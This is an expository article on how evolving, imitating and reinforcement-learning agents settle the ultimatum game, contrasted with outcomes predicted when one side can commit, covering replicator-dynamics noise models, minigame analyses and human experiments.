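# How adaptive learners settle the ultimatum game, compared with agents that can commit

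## The ultimatum game and the two outcomes that commitment predicts

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game that economists, psychologists and evolutionary theorists use to study how two parties divide a gain. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a fixed sum. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each takes their share; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment on the game, and researchers have since run thousands more.

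Standard game theory predicts that nearly the whole sum will go to whichever player can first commit to a position that the other must take or leave. Experimental subjects rarely split the money that way, and neither do many simulated populations whose members learn by trial and error. Much of the difference arises because a responder who is ready to refuse low offers loses nothing as long as nobody makes one.

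### The rules, with a pie of 40

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) uses a pie of 40 units. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units from 1 to 40 and keeps the rest. The rules exclude an offer of zero, which avoids a tie, since a responder offered nothing has no reason to prefer accepting to rejecting.

A strategy is a complete plan. The proposer's plan is a single offer, while the responder's plan gives an answer to each of the forty possible offers, so the responder has 2^40 possible plans, more than a trillion. Gale and colleagues keep only the forty that have a minimum acceptable offer. For example, a responder whose minimum is 9 accepts 9 or more and refuses anything lower. Most people behave like this in experiments, although Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that a few responders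 also turn down the rare offers of more than half.

Limiting responders to thresholds means that anyone who accepts 3 must also accept 9. Vanderschraaf (2025), in *“Anything Goes” in an Ultimatum Game?*, simulated evolving populations in smaller versions of the game, with five or ten possible offers. The populations most often ended at the lowest offer when responders could use any plan, but well above it when responders could use only thresholds. Nearly all evolutionary studies of the game assume thresholds, so some of their findings may depend on that assumption.

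### Forty equilibria and one that survives

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game, every pair in which the offer equals the threshold is a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose both are 9. If the proposer offers more, the responder still accepts and the proposer keeps less. If the proposer offers less, the responder refuses and the proposer loses all 31 units. The responder can't gain by changing either, because a lower threshold still yields 9 and a higher one yields nothing. The same argument works for every number from 1 to 40, so there are forty equilibria, (1, 1), (2, 2), ..., (40, 40).

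No other pair of these strategies is an equilibrium. If the offer exceeds the threshold, the proposer can cut it and keep the difference. If the offer is below the threshold, the responder gets nothing and would do better by accepting.

Nash equilibrium therefore rules out almost nothing about the split. To narrow down the equilibria, theorists usually turn to subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced. It requires each choice to be the best one available at that point in the game, even if the players never reach that point. If the proposer offers 4 units, the responder gets 4 by accepting and none by rejecting, so accepting is better. The same holds for any offer of at least 1, so the only threshold that meets the requirement is 1. A proposer who foresees this offers 1. Of the forty equilibria, only (1, 1) is subgame-perfect, with 39 units for the proposer and 1 for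 the responder.

The other thirty-nine all involve a responder who would refuse a positive offer. Such a threshold is weakly dominated. For example, a responder with a threshold of 1 accepts offers from 1 to 8, while a responder with a threshold of 9 refuses them and earns nothing. Both earn the same from offers of 9 or more. Refusing a positive offer therefore never earns the responder more, and a careful reasoner has grounds to discard the higher threshold. But if every proposer offers 9, a responder who would refuse 8 has the same income as one who would accept 1.

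That equality is decisive for players who learn from results instead of reasoning about the game. Gale and colleagues call the deletion of weakly dominated strategies "eductive", meaning that it depends on careful deduction, and argue that observed behaviour mostly comes from trial and error. A learner needs a difference in payoff to learn from. Suppose 999 proposers in a thousand offer 9 and the last one offers 4. A responder with a threshold of 9 then earns, on average, 0.004 units per game less than one who accepts everything. If all responders have a threshold of 9, the lone proposer who offers 4 loses 31 units in every game.

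Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) make the same comparison for a pie of 10 euros in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 euro loses 1 euro, but if the responder would have accepted 2, the proposer loses the 8 euros that offer would have left them.

Stubborn responders can make a higher offer worthwhile even if they are a minority. If a fraction q of responders refuse anything below 9 and the rest accept anything, a proposer who offers 1 earns 39(1 − q) on average, while one who offers 9 always earns 31. Offering 9 is better once q exceeds 8/39, or about 21%. By the same calculation, an equal split of 20 is better than offering 1 if at least a little under half of the responders refuse anything less than 20.

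### Why the first to bind takes nearly everything

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gave the classic account of commitment. It rests on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth. Once the buyer shows the seller the contract, a seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale has to accept that price.

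The commitment must be irrevocable, and the other side must see and understand it; otherwise the buyer gives up flexibility and gains nothing. Even the bet may fail, because the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The buyer must also commit first. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There the first firm offer wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it.

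In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer has that position. The rules make the offer final, and the responder, who cannot commit beforehand, must choose between that offer and nothing. This produces the subgame-perfect outcome, in which the responder gets 1.

The responder could instead commit publicly, before the proposer moves, to refusing any offer below 39. The proposer would then offer 39 and keep 1, because a lower offer would be refused and leave it with nothing. This is the responder-commitment outcome. The responder doesn't demand all 40 because the proposer would then get nothing either way and have no reason to agree. A "commitment-driven outcome" is either of these extremes, an offer of 1 or an offer of 39.

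Offers of 1 and 39 are both among the forty equilibria. The pie, the payoffs and the players' reasoning ability are the same in each, and the only difference is who commits first. The same backward reasoning that gives an offer of 1 gives an offer of 39 when the responder's threshold is public before the offer. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) studies a related game that produces a similar reversal by letting the proposer improve an offer after a refusal. The responder can then hold out, knowing that the proposer would rather add a little than end with nothing, and the unique subgame-perfect outcome leaves the proposer with the minimum.

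Who commits first also affects people's offers, at least in the predicted direction. In *Pre-commitment and personality*, Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues (2008) found that offers in a laboratory game rose when responders stated a binding minimum acceptable offer.

If both players bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, they may get nothing. In Schelling's version, the parties bargain by letter, and each signs a binding demand before the other's arrives. A proposer bound to offer 1 and a responder bound to refuse less than 39 cannot reach a deal. This danger is central to what writers on advanced AI call a commitment race.

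### The idealized committer

A pure committer, as theory defines it, chooses in advance a policy that covers every situation that might arise, and keeps to it even when breaking it would bring a larger payoff. Schelling's buyer approximates this with a contract, and other negotiators do so with a law or a reputation they need to keep.

Decision theorists also describe updateless agents, which need no commitment device. Whenever an updateless agent has to act, it works out which policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its present situation, and it follows that policy even if it never made the choice beforehand.

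Suppose a responder is offered 1. An ordinary payoff maximizer accepts, but an updateless responder compares whole policies. If proposers can foresee its policy and adjust to it, a threshold of 39 would have brought offers of 39, so it refuses the 1 and gets nothing on this occasion. If proposers cannot foresee its policy, a high threshold would not have raised any offer, so it accepts. In that case the ability to commit does not help it, just as a secret bet does not help the house buyer. The reasoning also assumes that the proposer adjusts. Two updateless agents that each count on the other to adjust face the same problem as in the example of the crossing letters.

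### What people do

Human subjects settle between the two extremes. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze had 42 subjects play 21 games with pies of 4 to 10 German marks, and play again a week later. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give a mean offer of 37% in the first round, with an equal split as the most common choice (7 of 21). In the second round, the mean fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused two offers in the first round and, in the second, five by Falk's count or six by Vanderschraaf's.

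Later experiments raised the average offer slightly. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4%, about 16 units out of 40, and a refusal rate of 16.2%. Average offers in individual studies ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. When the pie was larger, proposers offered a somewhat smaller share and responders refused less often. The effect on offers was less than six percentage points between the smallest stakes in the data and the largest, which were 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head.

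Sources disagree on how often people refuse very low offers. Güth and Kocher write that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20% of the pie, while Vanderschraaf puts refusals in that range at about half. Either rate makes very low offers a poor choice for proposers. Güth and Kocher report that, given actual refusal rates, proposers earn most by offering around 40% or an equal split.

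These results alone do not show that game theory is wrong about commitment. Eric van Damme points out in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (2014) that the theory does not require a player's payoff to equal the money the player takes home. A responder who would rather lose 4 units than see the proposer take 36 is not playing a dominated strategy by refusing. On the rival learning account, responders may care only about money and still refuse because they have never learned from experience to stop.

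The two explanations can be hard to separate in a single session, but they predict different effects of practice. If refusals were simply mistakes about money, responders who keep meeting low offers should refuse them less often over time. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers on repeated play and found that, as responders gained experience, they refused low offers more often and accepted high ones more often. They judged that preferences for reciprocity fit this pattern better than adaptive learning does. This is evidence against learning as the full explanation for human behavior, but it leaves open what happens to players with no sense of fairness to begin with, such as simulated learners.

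### Three ways to adapt

An adaptive learner shifts towards strategies that have had higher payoffs, without working out what the other side will do. Evolution, imitation and individual reinforcement all fit that description, but they differ in who changes and what information the change requires.

In an evolutionary process, each individual keeps one strategy for life. Strategies that earn more leave more copies in the next generation, and mutation supplies new ones. Under imitation, there are no births or deaths, and players copy someone who is doing better, so they must be able to observe others' incomes. Under reinforcement, a player repeats the choices that have paid well in its own past. This requires no population, since two such players are enough for a bargaining history to develop.

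Models of evolution and models of learning can share the same mathematics. Gale and colleagues use the replicator dynamics, equations from biology in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. They show that a model of learning agents with aspiration levels leads to the same equations. Results about evolving populations can therefore apply to some kinds of learning, though not automatically to every learning algorithm.

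All three processes adjust strategies through the games that players actually play. A responder who has never received an offer of 4 has had no chance to learn that accepting it earns more than refusing it, and in an evolving population, selection works against a high acceptance threshold only when some proposer makes a low offer. Proposers discover their errors at once, because a refusal leaves them with nothing. When early offers are lower than responders will accept, proposers start to raise their offers and responders start to lower their thresholds, and where they meet depends heavily on which side adjusts faster.

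## Imitating populations with noise: the model of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson

As low offers become rarer, a responder loses less by setting a high threshold. Gale and colleagues expressed this in equations and solved them by computer for the pie of 40. In most of their runs, offers settled between 7 and 10 units, far from both outcomes that commitment produces. Offers fell to 1 or near it mainly when proposers made many more random errors than responders, or when responders began by accepting almost anything.

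### The replicator equation

The model has two very large populations, one of proposers and one of responders, whose members meet at random. Let xᵢ be the share of proposers who offer i, and uᵢ the average income from that offer. A proposer who offers i keeps 40 − i whenever the responder's threshold is i or lower, so uᵢ is 40 − i multiplied by the share of such responders. If U is the average income of all proposers, the replicator equation is

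xᵢ′ = xᵢ(uᵢ − U)

where xᵢ′ is the rate at which the share changes. Offers that earn more than the average spread, and offers that earn less decline. The factor xᵢ is there because players copy what they see others do, so a common offer has more chances to spread than a rare one, and an offer that nobody makes cannot spread at all. The share yⱼ of responders with threshold j follows the same rule, yⱼ′ = yⱼ(vⱼ − V), where vⱼ is the average income from that threshold and V the average for all responders. With forty offers and forty thresholds, the model has eighty equations.

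Gale and colleagues derive the equation from a model of imitation. In each short period, a few players review their strategies by comparing a recent payoff with an aspiration level, which varies at random between a lowest and a highest value. A player whose payoff reaches the aspiration level keeps the same strategy, while a disappointed player copies a randomly chosen member of the same population. The chance of disappointment falls linearly as the payoff rises. Strategy i therefore loses users in proportion to its own rate of disappointment and gains them in proportion to the average rate, so its net gain is proportional to xᵢ(uᵢ − U).

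If all forty offers and all forty thresholds are equally common at the start, an offer of 20 earns 10 units on average and an offer of 9 earns about 7. An offer of 1 earns just under 1, because only one responder in forty accepts it. Among responders, a threshold of 1 earns 20.5, a threshold of 9 earns 19.6 and a threshold of 30 earns 9.6. Selection therefore quickly removes very low offers and very high thresholds, but it barely favors a threshold of 1 over a threshold of 9. Lower offers become profitable as the high thresholds disappear, but by then few proposers still offer less than 9, so responders who insist on 9 lose little. From this start, the equations lead to an offer of 9.

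### Adding noise

One objection to that result is that, under the replicator equation, a strategy's share can shrink towards zero and never recover. Once low offers have died out, responders lose nothing by being willing to reject them, so high acceptance thresholds may survive only because the model no longer tests them. Selten defended subgame perfection by supposing that every player occasionally makes mistakes, or "trembles". Every offer then occurs occasionally, and a responder who refuses 4 units loses them.

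Gale and colleagues therefore keep all forty offers and all forty thresholds in constant supply. The noisy replicator equation for proposers is

xᵢ′ = (1 − δₚ)xᵢ(uᵢ − U) + δₚ(θᵢ − xᵢ)

Here δₚ is the proposers' noise level, the fraction of them who choose a strategy without regard to what it earns in this game, and θᵢ is the probability that such a proposer chooses offer i. The first term is ordinary selection, slightly weakened. The second term moves each offer's share toward θᵢ, so no offer vanishes. Responders have a corresponding equation with their own noise level, δᵣ, and their own probabilities. In the main runs, noisy proposers and responders choose each of their strategies with probability 1/40.

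The noise represents mistakes by players who take part in many games and give none of them full attention. They sometimes mistake this game for another and learn a strategy that suits the other one. Later work made this confusion part of the learning process. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* describes a model by Mengel in which players who face several similar bargaining games learn how to sort them into categories as they play.

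The table gives the final offer for each pair of noise levels, always from a uniform start.

| Responder noise | Proposer noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The offer depends far more on the ratio of the two noise levels than on their size. Proposers end up offering 9 when responders are noisier, and 7 when the two levels are equal and positive. They offer 2 or 3 when they are ten times noisier than responders, and 1, the subgame-perfect outcome, when they are a hundred times noisier.

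Drift explains the pattern. Once nearly all proposers offer 9, every threshold from 1 to 9 earns almost the same, and noise spreads responders across that range. Enough responders keep thresholds near 9 to make lower offers unprofitable. Noise among proposers has the opposite effect because it produces some low offers, and responders with high thresholds lose payoff by rejecting them. If there are enough such offers, selection against high thresholds overcomes the drift.

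The offer of 7 at equal noise depends more on the model's details than the offer of 9 does. In an earlier version of the model, Binmore and Samuelson divided each growth rate by the population's average payoff. Equal noise then led to the subgame-perfect outcome, although noisier responders still led to an offer of 9. When offers are near 1, responders' average income is tiny, so dividing by it makes their learning much faster relative to the noise.

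In all these final states, responders refuse almost no offers, because at least 99% of proposers make the same offer and practically no responder insists on more. When that offer is 9, many responders would refuse 4, but hardly anyone offers it. In the human experiments, by contrast, responders refused about 16% of offers.

### Why responders might be noisier

The result depends on responders being at least as noisy as proposers. Gale and colleagues expect this because they think people take more care over decisions that matter more. At an offer of 9, a proposer can lose 31 units by getting it wrong, while a responder can lose at most 9, and less when offers are lower.

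To test the idea, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson made each population's noise depend on its stakes, setting it to αβ/(α + gap). The gap is the difference between the best and worst average incomes available to that population, β is the noise level when nothing is at stake, and α sets how large the stakes must be before players take care. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, noise ended at 0.0031 among proposers and 0.01 among responders. They tried sixteen combinations of α and β, with β ranging from 1 down to 0.001, and the offer was 9 every time.

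This is a real improvement because it makes the noise pattern a consequence of the game instead of an arbitrary assumption. It still depends on a claim about attention that the paper supports with argument rather than measurement.

The distribution of the noise matters as well as its amount. If noisy responders mostly pick thresholds close to 1, the final offer falls below a fifth of the pie; if they favour somewhat higher thresholds, it rises. Later critics of evolutionary models of the game focus on this kind of bias. But noise cannot sustain every threshold. When Gale and colleagues had noisy players choose the equal split, 20, with a probability of up to 0.95, the outcome hardly changed. A responder who insists on 20 when everyone offers 9 earns nothing, so selection removes that threshold as fast as noise supplies it. Drift can only move responders among thresholds that earn nearly the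 same. The exact figure of a little over 20% therefore deserves little weight, and Gale and colleagues write that they are "anxious that our results not be remembered for this number".

### A game with two offers

Eighty equations are hard to interpret, so Gale and colleagues also analyse a minigame with only two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses it, both get 0.

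Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. A high offer earns 2, and a low offer earns 3y on average. Proposers as a whole earn 2x + 3y(1 − x), so the replicator equation gives

x′ = x[2 − 2x − 3y(1 − x)] = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

A responder who accepts everything earns 2x + (1 − x), and one who refuses low offers earns 2x. The difference is 1 − x, the share of low offers, which gives

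y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The share of proposers who make high offers, x, rises as long as the share of responders who accept low offers, y, is below two-thirds. Meanwhile y can only rise, because refusing a low offer never earns more than accepting it. But y rises at a speed proportional to 1 − x, the share of low offers, so it slows to zero as low offers disappear. If x reaches 1 before y reaches two-thirds, both shares stop changing.

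One Nash equilibrium is the subgame-perfect outcome, with x = 0 and y = 1. The others form a line of states in which every proposer makes the high offer and at most two-thirds of responders would accept the low one. Without noise, a population that starts close to this line stays close to it, unless it starts near the end where y is two-thirds.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that y²(1 − y)/x stays constant along any path, which determines exactly where each starting point leads. High offers take over if y starts below two-thirds and x starts at or above 6.75y²(1 − y). If 30% of responders start by accepting low offers, at least 43% of proposers must start with high ones. If half of responders accept them, the figure is 84%. An even mixture on both sides therefore ends at the subgame-perfect outcome, although the uniform start in the full game did not.

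Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente (2024), in *Changing behaviour under unfairness*, prove that starting points divide in this way for any pair of offers. When the offers are an equal split and one-tenth, the high offer spreads while fewer than 56% of responders accept the low one. Raising the low offer to four-tenths raises this threshold to 83%, which favours the high offer, but responders also lose more money by refusing, so acceptance spreads faster. They explain refusals as a reaction to unfair treatment, but their equations do not require this because the only payoffs are shares of the money.

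### How much noise it takes

With noise that favours neither choice, and leaving out factors very close to 1, the equations become

x′ = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δₚ(½ − x)

y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δᵣ(½ − y)

Suppose that nearly every proposer makes the high offer, and write ε for the small share who do not. Noise creates low offers at a rate of about δₚ/2, and selection removes them at a rate of about ε(2 − 3y). The two balance when

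ε = δₚ / [2(2 − 3y)]

Among responders, selection raises y at the rate y(1 − y)ε, while noise pulls y back towards a half at the rate δᵣ(y − ½). Setting these equal and substituting for ε gives

δᵣ/δₚ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

The right-hand side is positive only when y is between a half and two-thirds. It grows without limit at both ends of that range and reaches its minimum of 3 + 2√2, about 5.8, at y = 2 − √2, about 0.586. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the equation has no solution, and the population drifts along the line of high offers until low offers are profitable again. It then moves to the subgame-perfect outcome.

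Above 5.8 the equation has two solutions, and the one with the lower y is stable. The upper one is unstable because a slight increase in acceptance reduces the loss from making low offers, so more of them appear and push acceptance higher still. The subgame-perfect outcome also remains stable, so the starting point still determines which of the two stable outcomes the population reaches.

If responders are ten times noisier than proposers, for example, about 47% of responders would refuse a low offer in the stable state. With proposer noise of 0.001, only about one offer in 800 is low, so refusals end about one game in 1,700. The share who would refuse depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels, because selection on responders is proportional to how often low offers are made, and low offers come from proposer noise. Making both kinds of noise a hundred times smaller would leave that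 share at 47%.

If noise rises as stakes fall, the ratio of responders' noise to proposers' noise doesn't have to be assumed separately. When most offers are high, the payoffs to a responder's two strategies differ by only 1 − x, which is close to zero, while proposers still have a good deal to lose, so responders are noisier. Gale and colleagues show that a stable state with high offers then exists whenever α and β are small enough.

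The outcome also depends on how much a proposer gains when a low offer is accepted. If that gain is 5 instead of 3, high offers are worthwhile only if at least 60% of responders would refuse low ones, but noise that favours neither response moves the share who would refuse towards half. The population therefore goes to the subgame-perfect outcome however noisy the responders are. It could stay at high offers only if the noise strongly favoured refusal.

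Gale and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Best Shot game, in which two players contribute in turn to a public good. Its subgame-perfect outcome also heavily favours the first mover, but people's behaviour in experiments by Prasnikar and Roth was consistent with it. In a two-choice version, the first mover earns 0.4 by contributing a lot. Contributing little earns 3.7 if the second mover makes up the difference and nothing otherwise. The first mover will therefore contribute a lot only if at least 89% of second movers would refuse to make up the difference, and unbiased noise cannot keep the share that high. The model thus accounts for fair-looking behaviour in the ultimatum game and its absence in Best Shot without assuming anything about fairness, though it does so only after the results were known.

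### From two offers back to forty

In the minigame, responders must be nearly six times as noisy as proposers, yet in the full game equal noise was enough for an offer of 7. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* connects the two by finding a separate minigame inside the full game for each equilibrium other than the subgame-perfect one. Equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilize, partly because proposers would lose more by departing from them and because noise produces more of the responders needed to sustain them.

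A proposer who offers 8 when the usual offer is 9 gains 1 unit if the responder accepts and loses 31 if the responder refuses. The lower offer is therefore unprofitable if more than one responder in 32 insists on 9, whereas in the minigame the share must exceed one in three. Noise that spread responders evenly over thresholds from 1 to 9 would put one in nine of them at 9. At an equal split, more than one responder in 21 would have to insist on 20 to make an offer of 19 unprofitable. Evenly spread noise would put one in 20 there, so selection could reduce their number only slightly before the lower offer became profitable.

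### Starting points and the passage of time

To check how much depends on the uniform start, which is a convenience, Gale and colleagues ran the full game, with noise that rises as stakes fall, from all 1,600 combinations of one initial offer and one initial threshold. They print the results for initial thresholds up to 14, and in these the initial offer makes no difference. Offers end at the responders' initial threshold if it is 9 or less, and at 10 if it is higher. But when proposers start below 10 and responders generally above about 25, the final offer is lower, because each side races to adjust to the other while responders earn almost nothing.

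Responders who begin by accepting everything therefore end with an offer of 1. Noise preserves existing stubbornness, up to about a quarter of the pie, but does not create much of it in a population that starts with none. The model therefore explains how a moderate offer lasts better than it explains where the offer comes from. Gale and colleagues look for the origin in everyday bargaining, where people rarely face a true ultimatum. A buyer who walks away from a fixed price can try another shop, and someone who refuses a poor deal in front of others may earn a reputation for toughness. People who bring habits from such settings into a laboratory would start with thresholds well above 20%.

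Offers also depended on how long the process had been running. From a uniform start, they paused at 9 after each member had reviewed its strategy roughly 12 to 15 times. When proposer noise was 0.1 and responder noise was lower, they paused at 7 after about 70 reviews. The pause occurred even at noise levels where the offer eventually fell to 1, so someone who watched only the medium run could not tell whether offers would stay near a fifth of the pie or fall to the subgame-perfect outcome.

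Roth and Erev, whose reinforcement learners are described next, explain the laboratory results as medium-run behaviour of this kind. Gale and colleagues partly agree, because widely scattered offers and frequent refusals can occur in their model only before it settles. They add that medium-run predictions depend on fine details of how people learn, while long-run predictions depend on a few general features. They would therefore prefer experiments long enough to reach the long run.

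Gale, Binmore and Samuelson expect the subgame-perfect outcome to return in an "ultralong run" that comes after the long run. The replicator equations treat populations as so large that chance averages out. In a real population, an unlikely series of accidents can move the whole group from one equilibrium to another, and over enough time they expect such jumps to favour an offer of 1. They do not calculate how long this takes, but they note that it takes longer as responders become noisier relative to proposers. They guess that it takes too long to matter for experiments with people. That guess is less safe for simulated agents, which can play vastly more rounds.

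### What could evolve and what had to

In *Fairness and commitment*, a chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2014) first examines the role of commitment in the ultimatum game. He then uses the replicator dynamics to ask whether strategies that careful reasoning rules out can survive evolution, and considers trembles, recombination and mutation as possible threats to them.

Harms and Skyrms (2007) summarize this line of work in *Evolution of Moral Norms*. Refusal of low offers can survive both in the two-population model and in Harms's version with a single population, whose members are sometimes proposers and sometimes responders. In both models, weak selection in one direction balances weak mutation in the other. Harms and Skyrms stress that this outcome is possible but not inevitable, since other starting points and patterns of mutation give other results. They see some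 support for this in the wide variety of ultimatum behaviour that anthropologists have found in small-scale societies. Because behaviour in the game varies with other features of a society, they conclude that the relevant norms probably evolved across many kinds of interaction. They cite a model by Zollman that mixes ultimatum games with games in which both sides make demands at once, where the equal split evolves more readily than in either game alone.

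A more basic objection is that our ancestors may never have played this game. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, argue against Skyrms that early humans lived in small bands and met repeatedly, whereas the ultimatum game requires a proposer with no reputation to maintain. This is a strong objection to reading the replicator equation as a history of human fairness. It applies less to Gale and colleagues, who already trace people's initial thresholds to other kinds of bargaining. But the more those other games explain, the less is left for drift to explain about people. The objection does not apply to simulated learners, which may play only the ultimatum game.

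### Which learning rules give the same result

The replicator equation is only one description of learning. The minigame result requires responders to react weakly to weak incentives. Gale and colleagues argue that the stable state exists under almost any rule in which a strategy's growth increases smoothly with its payoff advantage and falls to zero when the advantage does, though the state's location depends on the rule. If proposers learn faster than responders, more starting points lead to high offers. Policy-gradient algorithms, which shift an agent's choice probabilities in small steps towards choices with higher payoffs, could plausibly behave the same way.

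The result fails if every responder switches to whatever is best at the moment, however small the advantage, because a single low offer in a million is then enough to make all of them accept everything. Proposers then learn that low offers work. The result also fails in a population without variety. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* contrasts replicator models with adaptive dynamics, a method that assumes everyone plays the same strategy at any given time. Without further restrictions, adaptive dynamics leads to the subgame-perfect outcome, while a replicator model by Seymour, with a steady inflow of mutations, can settle far from it.

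Players may also learn from a few trials instead of averages. Lahkar and Mahanta (2025), in *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame*, study players who try each strategy a fixed number of times against random opponents and then adopt the one that did better. In their game, the high offer is half the pie and the low offer is 1 unit.

With one trial of each strategy, the population always reaches the subgame-perfect outcome. A proposer adopts the high offer only after a responder refuses the low one, so the share of high offers, x, comes to equal the share of responders who refuse low offers. A responder adopts this strategy only if they meet a high offer when trying it and a low offer when trying acceptance, which has probability x(1 − x). The two shares are therefore equal only if x = x(1 − x), which requires x to be zero.

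With two trials and a pie of more than 4 units, nearly every starting point leads instead to a state in which 53% of proposers make the high offer and 69% of responders accept the low one. Refusal persists because some responders draw unlucky samples. A responder may meet one generous proposer while trying out refusal and two mean ones while trying out acceptance. Refusing then looks better, because it earned an average of a quarter of the pie and accepting earned only 1 unit. This state is not a Nash equilibrium, and it does not depend on unused thresholds, because responders refuse offers in about 15% of games. This is close to the refusal rate in human experiments, but the figure rises to about 23% with three trials, so the match is not strong evidence.

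With three trials and a pie of more than 6 units, there is a stable state with only 21% high offers, and the subgame-perfect outcome is also stable. Players with large samples behave almost like best repliers, so for a pie of fixed size, enough trials make the subgame-perfect outcome the only stable one and leave responders in a weaker bargaining position.

The last of these models, from *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002), has no population to imitate. Two individuals play the minigame repeatedly, with the same payoffs as in the version by Gale and colleagues. Each player repeats an action that met their aspiration and may abandon one that did not. Aspirations move gradually towards recent payoffs, with an occasional random shock. When shocks are rare and aspirations move slowly, the players agree almost all the time, on either the high offer or the low one. Which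 offer prevails depends on how widely the shocks scatter aspirations. If a shock can produce any aspiration, both agreements keep recurring. In a simulation of 20 million rounds, the proposer made the high offer 62% of the time and the responder refused a low offer in 1.5% of rounds.

Moderate offers survive under this rule too, but for a different reason. A responder who has grown used to 2 is dissatisfied with 1 and may refuse it for a while, during which the proposer earns nothing and may give in. Napel finds that players do better on average if they are slow to lower their aspirations and slow to abandon an action that has failed. This slowness resembles commitment, although neither player plans it or knows that the other exists. It also has the familiar drawback that when both players are slow to abandon a failed action, they spend more rounds earning nothing and their combined income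 falls.

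## Reinforcement learners and the four-country experiment of Roth and Erev

A reinforcement learner adjusts only to its own payoffs, so it needs nobody to imitate. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated such learners in the ultimatum game and in two other games whose subgame-perfect outcomes are just as lopsided, and compared them with human subjects. People and simulated learners both moved quickly towards the subgame-perfect outcome in the other two games, but neither did in the ultimatum game. With most versions of the learning rule, simulated proposers were usually still offering between 20% and 50% of the pie after 100,000 rounds. One version brought offers down to the minimum, but it took up to a million rounds.

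### Ten rounds in four countries

The human data on the ultimatum game come from an experiment that Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir published in 1991. Subjects in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. They kept the same role throughout and learned only the results of their own games. Proposers divided 1,000 tokens in multiples of 5, so a subgame-perfect proposer would offer 5 tokens or none.

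In the first round, the most common offer was 500 in every country. In the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had fallen to 400 in Israel, and in Japan the most common offers were 450 and 400. (Roth and Erev report what proposers demand for themselves, so a demand of 600 in their paper is an offer of 400 here.) By then the distributions of offers differed significantly between every pair of countries except the United States and Slovenia. The groups had moved apart with experience, and none was close to an offer of 5.

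The same experiment included a market game. Several buyers, usually nine, each made one bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to any of them. The seller could accept or refuse the highest bid, and if the seller refused, everyone got nothing. In the subgame-perfect outcome, competition among the buyers gives the seller 995 or 1,000 tokens. First-round bids were scattered, but by the tenth round the price had reached that level in all four countries. By then, the share of all bids at the highest feasible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70%, depending on the country.

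Prasnikar and Roth used the same format of ten rounds with changing opponents for the Best Shot game, and Gale and colleagues later tried to explain the results with their own model. If the first mover contributes nothing, the second mover earns the most by contributing four units, which leaves $3.70 for the first mover and $0.42 for the second. When subjects knew both players' payoffs, every first mover had learned to contribute nothing before the tenth round. Subjects who knew only their own payoffs moved in the same direction more slowly.

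A simple dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't easily explain all of this, because many second movers in Best Shot came to accept a division of about nine to one. A dislike of unfair treatment might still explain it, because first movers in Best Shot cannot offer an even split. If the first mover contributes anything and the second mover contributes nothing, the second mover earns at least five times as much as the first. A second mover therefore has less reason to take a contribution of zero as an insult than a responder whose proposer could have offered half.

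### A rule that adds up payoffs

Roth and Erev's alternative explanation uses learners with no view about fairness at all. Each simulated player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy it could use. If a player uses strategy k in round t and receives a payoff of x, the propensity for that strategy grows by the payoff:

qₖ(t + 1) = qₖ(t) + x

The player's other propensities stay the same. In each round, the player picks a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the propensities:

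pₖ(t) = qₖ(t) / Σⱼ qⱼ(t)

Roth and Erev chose this rule because it reproduces two findings from the psychology of learning in people and animals. Choices that led to good results become more frequent, and learning starts fast and then slows. It slows because a payoff of 5 matters much more when the propensities add up to 10 than when they add up to 5,000. The rule also uses only information that the subjects had. A proposer whose offer is refused doesn't find out which offer would have succeeded, and neither player needs to know how the other is paid.

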